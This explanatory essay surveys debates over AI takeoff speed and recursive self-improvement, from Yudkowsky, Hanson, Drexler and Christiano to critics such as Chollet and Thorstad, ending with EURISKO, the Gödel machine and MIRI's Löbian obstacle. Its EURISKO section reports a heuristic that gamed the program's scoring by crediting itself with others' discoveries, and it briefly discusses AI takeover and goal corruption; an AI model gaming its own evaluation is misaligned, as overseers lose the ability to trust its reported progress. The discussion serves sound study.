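- **Knowledge:** People had built up Go tactics over centuries and taught them to children from an early age. DeepMind threw all of this away and the program got better. Yudkowsky had understood Hanson to say that the need for such knowledge would prevent rapid gains across many domains.
- **Concentration:** One laboratory had done it with a simple design and four of Google's specialised chips. It hadn't needed a market full of companies selling it specialised parts.
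- **Speed:** In about two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. This happened without the AI redesigning itself, so Yudkowsky thought something that looked like foom might not even need self-improvement.

He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress. He conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But the program learned in three days what humans needed centuries to learn from the same rules.

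Hanson replied that the program was one more simple, general tool, like many before it. Computers had long been better than humans at sorting lists, and linear regression at making predictions. Each of these tools works on many problems, but programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. Architecture can matter a great deal in a simple tool, but Hanson thought it mattered much less in a system made of many parts. He had never claimed that all the simple tools had already been found, so he saw the discovery of another as little evidence of whether a few of them would be enough for human-level AI. He thought progress averaged over all domains had been slow, and he estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

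Readers questioned Hanson's view that AlphaGo Zero was just one more tool. Similar neural networks had already worked on image recognition and Atari games, so AlphaGo Zero looked to some of them like part of a trend in which a few general methods replaced many specialised ones. One reader who found Hanson's view more convincing said it would be evidence for Yudkowsky if AI systems kept gaining abilities over the long run without becoming more complex.

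Hanson was right that success at Go doesn't show that simple methods are enough for everything. A Go program can quickly play millions of games, each with a clear winner, whereas somebody testing a drug or a chip design may wait months for an ambiguous result. But Yudkowsky had the stronger case on the narrower point, because in at least one domain with a rich human tradition, the accumulated knowledge turned out to be unnecessary and a single laboratory got far ahead.

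### Drexler's improvement without a self

Yudkowsky usually pictured a single AI that would improve itself once somebody had built it and switched it on. Hanson instead expected many companies to trade specialised parts. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, also rejected the picture of a single self-improving system, and he described how recursive improvement could work without one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that researchers had been picturing advanced AI as the mind of a rational agent, based on idealised models of human decision-makers. Drexler proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what they use them for.

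*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), the slides for a talk Drexler gave that January, sets out the argument. AI systems come from research and development. They perform tasks, or in Drexler's terms provide services, and they will gradually take over more of the tasks that humans do. Research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". As AI takes over those tasks, AI technology improves AI technology, and the range of services grows until it covers nearly everything people want done.

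In a laboratory of this kind, one system might write training code, another might generate test problems, and a third might look for wasted computation. None of them would need to understand or edit itself. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that developers would "pounce on" each advance in learning methods and build it into more and more services, including the service of developing new services. Drexler thought general intelligence amounted to a development process that could produce a system for any new task, even if no single system could do them all.

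Drexler described recursive self-improvement without a seed AI, so objections to a program rewriting its own source code don't apply to his version. The process could still be fast, since he expected AI to advance the technology "at AI speed". One company could also own all the services and keep their results secret, in which case the intelligence explosion would happen across its whole research department. The case for many projects, rather than just many services, therefore still depends on Hanson's arguments about leaks and trade.

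People who expected unified agents objected that there might be a market for them. Even if services could do all the productive work in an economy, someone who wants more money might prefer a single agent that can earn it with hardly any supervision. If enough customers want that, companies will try to build it, even if separate services are safer. Drexler's report gives good reasons to think recursive improvement doesn't require such an agent, but it doesn't show that nobody will build one. Four years later, he wrote that language models were unlike anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted the situation quite well.

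### Christiano's mediocre self-improver

By then, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was the leading defender of gradual takeoff. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the "gradualist torch" as passing to him from Hanson, but adds that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly less intelligent one. He thought this earlier AI would change the world almost as much. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using it to speed up their research.

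A small example shows why this need not produce a jump. Human researchers make 10 units of progress every year, while AI makes 1 unit in the first year and doubles its output each year after that. The combined annual totals are 11, 12, 14, 18, 26 and 42 units. AI overtakes the humans in the fifth year without a sudden change in the total, which grows by 44% that year and 62% the next.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) contains the most direct replies to each of these steps. Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what went into the human brain but can't get a tenth of the way to the Moon, that the Wright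 brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the finished aeroplane, and that no earlier cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano had anticipated the argument from chimpanzees and considered it the best one for a fast takeoff. He answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, so an ability such as doing science could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, will look for useful abilities from the beginning. Yudkowsky replied that this showed only that AI might develop differently. Humans gained an enormous range of abilities from fairly few genetic changes, he argued, so at least some small changes to the design of a mind have huge effects.

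Yudkowsky returned to the nuclear pile to discuss self-improvement. Raising k from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows, so he argued that a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month or even an hour. This holds for the pile, but the speed of the change depends on how long each round takes. After 1,000 rounds, a quantity that multiplies by 1.001 each time has grown about 2.7-fold, while one that multiplies by 0.999 has shrunk to 37% of its original size. That difference takes less than two minutes to appear if each round lasts a tenth of a second, and 83 years if each round lasts a month.

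Christiano also thought the threshold was in the wrong place. Humans and their tools already make progress that leads to more progress, so the process passed the threshold long ago, though it has been slow. AI would take over the work once it was about as fast as human researchers. He asked why this would happen only when AI could double its abilities in ten seconds, if human researchers took a year to double them.

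### Why "slow" is still fast

Christiano stated his view as a testable prediction. He expected a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, more than six times as fast.

If annual growth rises from 3% to 10%, 15%, 20% and 35% in four successive years, output slightly more than doubles. If output then doubles again in the fifth year, Christiano's forecast is correct. If growth in the four years before that one-year doubling is instead 3%, 3%, 5% and 10%, output rises by only about 23% over those years and the takeoff is fast.

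Even the first of these would be faster than any past growth in the world economy. In the 2021 conversation, Christiano described AI making all of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky had used the same kind of shrinking series in 1998 for computers doing chip research. Christiano disagreed with him mainly about what would happen before the series began and how quickly it would start. He expected that AI would need around a year to become twice as useful when it first matched humans, while Yudkowsky thought this could take weeks or less.

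The word "slow" is therefore misleading. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still steep. Davidson's model, which starts from assumptions much like Christiano's, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

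Yudkowsky objected that the test relied on world output, which measures much more than technology. He said that by 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. Regulators could hold back self-driving cars or AI house-builders in the same way. He expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. An AI laboratory could therefore make steady progress for years with very little effect on the growth figures, and Christiano's forecast would fail even though the technology had advanced gradually.

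The test also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. If AI researchers need only three years to get from useful assistants to superintelligence, there isn't time for a four-year doubling in between. Christiano accepted that his forecast would probably be wrong if everything changed as early as 2025, because he had assumed a mature industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. He explained AlphaGo Zero the same way. DeepMind had entered a field where few people had spent much money, and large improvements are easier to find there than in an industry where companies are already spending all they can.

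Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would make programming much faster well before anything like foom. When he asked for bets about 2025, Yudkowsky answered that his more confident claims were about a later stage, after an early period he found hard to predict. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could hardly say events had surprised other people without making predictions himself. They later recorded different odds on how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

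## The case that self-improvement will not run away

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would start to speed up its own development, but both expected it to happen. Other writers think the process will never run away. They raise at least three different objections: that the loop does not exist, that it does not accelerate, and that it does not go far.

AI's role in building better AI has become hard to deny. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* Many sceptics accept that this loop exists but deny that progress will accelerate as a result. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from 2026, predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that friction and repetition will increase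 as companies add more agents and computing power. The futurist Ramez Naam calculated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Others accept some acceleration but doubt that it would go far. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an early forum list, quotes Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer and brain researcher, who thought a computer that could design faster computers might speed up progress for a while but would eventually reach limits on computers' size and speed. The list's reply is that physical limits still allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates rapid improvement in the models from their effects on society, which also depend on how quickly people adopt them.

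Whether the growth rate rises does not determine how much total growth occurs. Something that grows by a constant 10% a year is nearly 14,000 times as large after a century. Something that doubles in a month, then in two weeks, then in one week, and then stops has grown only eightfold, even though its growth rate rose sharply before it stopped.

### Chollet's model of a stagnating AI

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep learning library Keras, has argued against a runaway since 2012. The number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but Chollet (2012) judged in *The Singularity is not coming* that physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He thought the extra scientists had only made up for the growing difficulty of important discoveries.

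He illustrated this with a simulated field of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher averaged 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet then imagined an AI that studies AI and rewrites its own code after every discovery. Each discovery makes it faster but is less important than the last by a constant factor, so the total impact of the discoveries approaches a ceiling. In his model the AI's speed depends on that total, so its speed approaches a ceiling too. Eventually it makes ever smaller discoveries at a nearly constant pace, and its progress falls towards zero.

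This result follows from the assumptions, because a field with only 100 discoveries has to run out. The simulation gives no reason to think AI research is close to that point. The three averages also don't fall by a constant factor. The second researcher achieves 61% less than the first, but the third achieves only 21% less than the second. Chollet, who told readers to take the model as something they had read on a random blog, accepted that progress might be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. His model therefore supports the claim that self-improvement must end better than it supports the claim that self-improvement can't go far first.

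### Whether intelligence is general

Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", criticized the idea of intelligence that the argument for runaway self-improvement relies on. Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus, and he doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. If intelligence depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing, improving the brain alone can't raise it indefinitely, just as a faster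 conveyor belt can't by itself speed up a whole factory.

Yudkowsky answered that most of the problems in that average have no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He compared several ways of predicting coin flips. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips: after M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) chance of being heads, so after four heads and no tails the chance is 5/6. It can learn any fixed bias, but if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, it only learns that a third of the flips are heads, while a person notices the pattern and can predict every flip.

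None of these methods beats chance on a fair coin, but each works in a wider range of realistic cases than the one before. Humans are more general than octopuses in this sense, which is why humans can walk on the Moon. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine more general than a human.

Part of Chollet's argument holds, because any learner needs some experience of its environment. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that it may not need much, and that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. Neither estimated how much experience AI research would require. The amount matters because an AI would get much of that experience from experiments that take time and computing power.

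### Culture, tools and lone geniuses

Chollet also argued that people owe most of their abilities to civilisation. Children who grow up without human contact never learn to speak properly, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had few chances to use their gift. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Since it takes a civilisation to build an AI more intelligent than a person, Chollet saw no reason to think that one such AI could build a better one by itself.

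Yudkowsky had a separate answer to each part:

- **Upbringing:** Human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution could rely on their presence. This doesn't tell us how much of human ability comes from outside the brain, or whether an engineer could build a mind that needs less help.
- **Genius:** Humans are too alike for their differences to show what is possible. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection therefore can't easily build a complex ability that only geniuses have. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than normal either, and studying the cleverest chimpanzees would not have revealed what humans could do.
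- **Civilisation:** A group isn't always better than an individual. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with four chess masters to lead them.

The argument about genius is a good reply to Chollet's claim that high-IQ people show the limits of intelligence. Kasparov's chess victory is weaker evidence. He had learned from generations of earlier players, so his win shows that one mind can use a culture's knowledge better than a crowd can, but not that it can do without that knowledge. Yudkowsky's example of a mind that did without it was AlphaGo Zero, which had the advantage of a game it could play against itself millions of times.

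Chollet also claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but could not run new physical experiments, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. This is only his intuition, but it is hard to believe that such researchers would make no difference. Even by his guess, other constraints would cancel out 95% of the gain.

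### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's most important evidence came from existing feedback loops, such as robots that help make better robots, investors who reinvest their gains, and science that gives scientists better tools. He argued that such systems improve linearly or level off because bottlenecks and opposing forces appear as they grow. He wrote that no complex real-world system keeps multiplying by a constant factor greater than one.

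Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has done so, since people usually find ways around shortages. He also argued that you can't infer a feedback loop's speed from its existence. A nuclear weapon and a savings account both contain positive feedback, but the growth of one is no guide to the growth of the other.

The economy is a good counterexample to Chollet's general rule. But Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, which he blamed on human bureaucracy and the need to teach each new generation from scratch. Science is the most relevant example, and it remains unresolved. AI researchers that can copy one another's knowledge might avoid much of the slowdown if it comes from longer training and poor coordination, but they will face it too if the cause is that the remaining discoveries are harder.

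Scientific progress also has no agreed unit. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition has fallen by a factor of about three each year since 2012. AI research has progressed exponentially by this measure, but someone judging it by how much better we understand intelligence might call the same progress linear.

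### How Chollet's position has changed

François Chollet, in an interview clip from AI Podcast, called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". But he argued that it would not cause an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck.

His language about intelligence has changed more noticeably. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that by 2025 he was distinguishing memorised skill from real intelligence and hoped for systems that could adapt to new problems. In March 2026 he launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar video games without instructions. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that "a human is generally intelligent" and can work out a new game while playing it. He thought the models of the time had more knowledge than a person but were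 bad at recombining it.

This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2017 essay. If a system can absorb more of human culture than any person and still lack an important ability, then culture isn't the only thing holding it back, and a better mind might make a large difference. According to an automatic summary by Summify, Chollet predicts general AI as early as 2030 and his laboratory is aiming for recursive self-improvement, though such a summary is weak evidence of his exact views. His argument about bottlenecks could still be right, because it doesn't depend on denying that intelligence is general.

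### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He argued against the narrower claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

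Runaway self-improvement requires extraordinary growth. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubles every two years, it takes 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compared such models to a 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but it slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion.

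Thorstad starts from the premise that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. He doesn't argue that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed said automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Thorstad could agree that this is possible and still consider it very unlikely.

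One reason Thorstad gives to expect growth to slow is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that AI researchers would be fishing in the same pond. But harder problems need not slow a loop that also produces more researchers. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, but also doubles the amount of work AI can do. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 25% longer, and progress slows. Thorstad is right that small increases in difficulty compound over many rounds, but so do increases in the number of AI researchers.

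Another reason is bottlenecks. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster, however good the AI gets. This is a strong argument against an unlimited speed-up, though a tenfold one would still fit a decade of work into a year. The argument is less useful as a forecast, because nobody knows which tasks will remain slow. The Hindustan Times article suggests that an AI might struggle to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, but it also notes that designing algorithms had seemed one of the safer jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

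Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together creates dangerous heat. These limits are a serious obstacle to the chip loop but a much smaller one to the software loop.

His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

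The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One possible candidate is used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which measures tasks by how long they take a human. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's models could do tasks of a little under an hour in early 2025, and tasks longer than a working day by mid-2026. This suggests that at least one sensible measure doesn't rise in a straight line. It doesn't show that intelligence keeps pace with its inputs, because the measure covers only some kinds of work and developers kept using more computing power.

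### Chalmers and Bostrom under examination

Thorstad quotes Good's argument as the classic statement of the hypothesis but directs his detailed criticism at Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis with the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that a single example can't establish what will happen over many rounds of improvement, especially one from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers's example also covers only one generation, while even the weaker version of the thesis that he needs might have to hold for dozens.

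Bostrom gave more reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad finds most of them plausible but too weak. For example, Bostrom suggests that an AI might learn a great deal from the Library of Congress, but Thorstad replies that humanity already has the library and isn't superintelligent. Bostrom also suggests that one software insight might suddenly produce superintelligence, which Thorstad considers little more than a restatement of the hope that an explosion will happen.

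The most technical dispute concerns recalcitrance, the divisor in Bostrom's formula. To get a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, he assumed that an AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence I and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = I² in suitable units. He based the second assumption on Moore's law, reasoning that if capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays constant, each additional unit must be getting easier to produce.

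Thorstad answers that effort did not stay constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold. This weakens Bostrom's model less than Thorstad suggests, because Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit. Over the same period, the number of transistors added by each doubling grew by a factor of millions, so the effort per transistor fell enormously.

The result is different if every doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence. In that case the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteenfold, and if that trend continues, Bostrom's model doesn't produce even exponential growth. Thorstad's criticism depends mainly on his claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware improves, and the disagreement is again about how to measure intelligence.

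Even if Thorstad's critique is correct, AI could still match or surpass humans, and automated research could still speed up progress for a while. He distinguishes the claim he attacks from more modest economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. He also welcomes attempts to argue that AI is dangerous without assuming an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they must explain how AI could take control if rivals had time to react, how less powerful systems could do permanent damage to humanity, and why people should act now.

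If automated research fit ten years of AI progress into one year and then hit a bottleneck, Thorstad's hypothesis would be false, but governments would have had only one year to deal with a decade of change. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and note that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the curve for automated AI research will start to flatten, and recommend watching for signs of friction.

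### What the "self" refers to

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raised the separate question of what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Making a new model takes AI theorists, programmers, engineers, people who find training data, teams that check the result for safety, and data centres full of chips. Most improvement in AI today comes from an industrial process run by companies, although the word "self" suggests a single mind working on itself.

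This is a fair complaint about the term, but the argument for acceleration doesn't require any system to improve itself, as Drexler's account of AI services had already shown. Genewein and colleagues use "recursive improvement" for this route to superintelligence, which includes cases such as an AI that creates better training data for the next model. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in reply to Chollet, arguing that it matters little in practice whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, provided it pursues its goals coherently.

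Salvaggio's more substantial objection concerns how the loop would judge its own work. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and produces a howl. Many agents that share the same training may likewise repeat one another's ideas. Developers have made models much better at programming and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, but it is much harder to check whether a research question is worth pursuing.

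He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but when an approach wasn't working, they failed to recognise it and start again. Better models might overcome this. Until they do, an AI can improve a program by itself when a test can measure the program's speed or accuracy, but it will need people to judge whether a new research direction is any good.

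## Early attempts to build self-improving programs

The designer of a self-improving program has to decide what the program may change and how it will tell good changes from bad ones. Between 1976 and 2022, researchers tried two main ways of judging changes. Some had the program try a change and score the result, while others wanted it to prove beforehand that the change would help.

### EURISKO

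In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for new mathematical concepts by making small changes to the definitions of old ones. It started from set theory and got as far as prime numbers, but then found little of interest. Lenat concluded that AM needed new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it had reached, but had no way to discover them. In 1976 he conceived EURISKO, a program meant to discover such heuristics. He described the next six years of work in *EURISKO* (1983).

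Lenat first let the heuristics edit one another, and the results were terrible. AM's definitions had been a couple of lines of code, so a small change often produced another sensible definition. Some heuristics ran to more than a page, and a small change to that much code usually breaks it. So Lenat divided each heuristic into many short labelled parts, with separate places for different kinds of test and action. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of edit began to produce usable rules.

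EURISKO could edit its concepts, the heuristics that worked on those concepts, and the heuristics that worked on other heuristics. It could also add new kinds of labelled part. Lenat stored the control code in the same form so that EURISKO could rewrite it too, but its attempts always introduced bugs.

EURISKO gave each concept and heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with its record. In one case it took a heuristic that had often succeeded and tried to generalize it by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new rule passed its first relevance check much more often but was useful no more often than the original, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and tracked how well they did. One rule it kept was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

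EURISKO's best-known success came in a wargame, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The game's rules filled more than a hundred pages and each ship had about 50 settings, so nobody could check every design. EURISKO simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and wrote design rules that would have favoured the winner. If several design rules fitted, it built new fleets to test them against one another. This took 1,300 hours of computing time.

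Lenat had started EURISKO off with a fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, and most players brought something similar to the national tournament in 1981. EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and sank only 5, which left 81 against 15. Four exchanges later, the enemy had no ships left. The fleet won the tournament, the organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. Some of what it had learned carried over, including a rule that the best design is nearly, but not quite, extreme.

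Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next power of ten down, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat looked through the results about once every 12 hours of running time, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program about 40%. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's account, *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, suggests a smaller role for him, mentioning "some help from its inventor". The wins are therefore good evidence of what a person and a self-modifying program can do together, but weak evidence of what the program could have done alone.

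EURISKO also exploited a loophole in its own scoring. One new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any ordinary safeguard he might add, so he put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't change it. Any self-modifying program that can edit the code that judges its changes can raise its score without getting any better.

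EURISKO did less well in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, but it had not found a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find.

Ken Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO at MIT, had a more general explanation of why such programs stall. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argued that a program's new concepts must be usable as raw material for the next round of discovery. AM had reached numbers through a rule that turned all lists of the same length into one standard list. The rule relied on the structure of its inputs, which the standard lists lacked, so it couldn't work on its own results. AM used the rule only once, which shows that a valuable improvement can prevent further improvement.

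### What the forums made of it

In *Recursion Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. It could change the rules that changed its rules, which made it more recursive than humans or natural selection, but it still "ran out of steam". He attributed this to a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. EURISKO made changes blindly or by following simple rules, so each improvement led to too few further improvements. A commenter replied that human insights run out in the same way and that Yudkowsky was treating insight as a kind of magic.

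Hanson preferred Lenat's own explanation. In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted in their book, he wrote that Lenat had come to think AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that architecture was overrated. Lenat therefore started Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson argued that if Lenat was right, an intelligence explosion caused by a better architecture was less plausible. Yudkowsky replied with only the titles of five of his earlier essays. Hanson took their main point to be that an AI should generate specific knowledge from general principles instead of being told it piece by piece.

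EURISKO had little knowledge and little insight, so it fits both explanations. It is clearer evidence against the idea that a program only needs access to its own rules to start runaway self-improvement.

### The Gödel machine

EURISKO judged a change by a limited number of trials, so a bad rule could survive through luck or cheating. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, designed a program that would avoid this. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), he described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It works like this:

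1. A programmer supplies an ordinary problem-solving program, which doesn't have to be very good, and a proof searcher.
2. The programmer also writes axioms describing the hardware, the entire starting code (including the proof searcher), whatever people know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect.
3. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof.
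4. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search.
5. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite and the new code takes over.

Schmidhuber noted in a short history of AI, *2006* (2007), that a rewrite could even destroy the proof searcher, provided the machine had first proved that this would increase its utility.

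The comparison in step 4 is the basis for his claim that every rewrite is globally optimal. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite that makes it 10% faster, but another hour of searching might find one that makes it twice as fast. It can't accept the first until it has proved that accepting it is better than continuing to search, so it can't get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a larger one. But the rewrite is optimal only if the axioms are true, and the machine will miss any improvement whose value it can't prove.

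Nobody built a useful Gödel machine, partly because the search for proofs is so slow. The search divides computing time among all possible programs that might produce a proof, and in its basic form each additional bit of length halves a program's share. A program 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen letters of text, gets roughly one step in every 10³⁰. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to reach that program's first step. The search is optimal in the sense that its running time grows at the best possible rate as problems get larger, but this ignores constant factors, which can be enormous. Schmidhuber argued that the machine could reduce these delays by rewriting its own search, but it would first have to use the slow search to find a proof that the rewrite was useful.

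Another reason is that improvements to AI rarely come with proofs. Whether adding a layer to a program that classifies photographs will help depends on what future photographs look like, and nobody knows how to write axioms that settle the question. Schmidhuber argued in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if there is no provably useful, globally optimal way to rewrite the program, humans won't find one either. That may be true, but engineers don't need one, because they usually adopt a change on the grounds that it worked in a test.

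### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI was interested in proof for safety reasons. If an AI rewrites itself 1,000 times and each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. Proofs could in principle remove this risk, but Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty that would remain even if the AI could search for proofs quickly. The announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) introduced a draft of their paper. Paul Christiano had helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop. "Tiling" refers to agents that build similar agents, which build similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

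Imagine an AI that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. It has designed a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The AI can't check every action its successor will ever take, because the successor will think of things that it can't. It needs a general argument:

- The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
- Whatever these axioms prove is true.
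- So every action the successor takes will be safe.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust as the ability to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the AI from proving the second step. According to the theorem, if a set of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove that action b is safe, then b is safe", it can also prove outright that b is safe.

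The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If these axioms prove S, then b is safe." If the axioms prove S, they can also prove that they do, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together with S, this implies that b is safe, so a proof of S would give the AI a proof that b is safe. If the AI also trusts its own proofs, it can conclude that b is safe whenever the axioms prove S. This conclusion is S itself, so the AI has now proved S, and therefore that b is safe.

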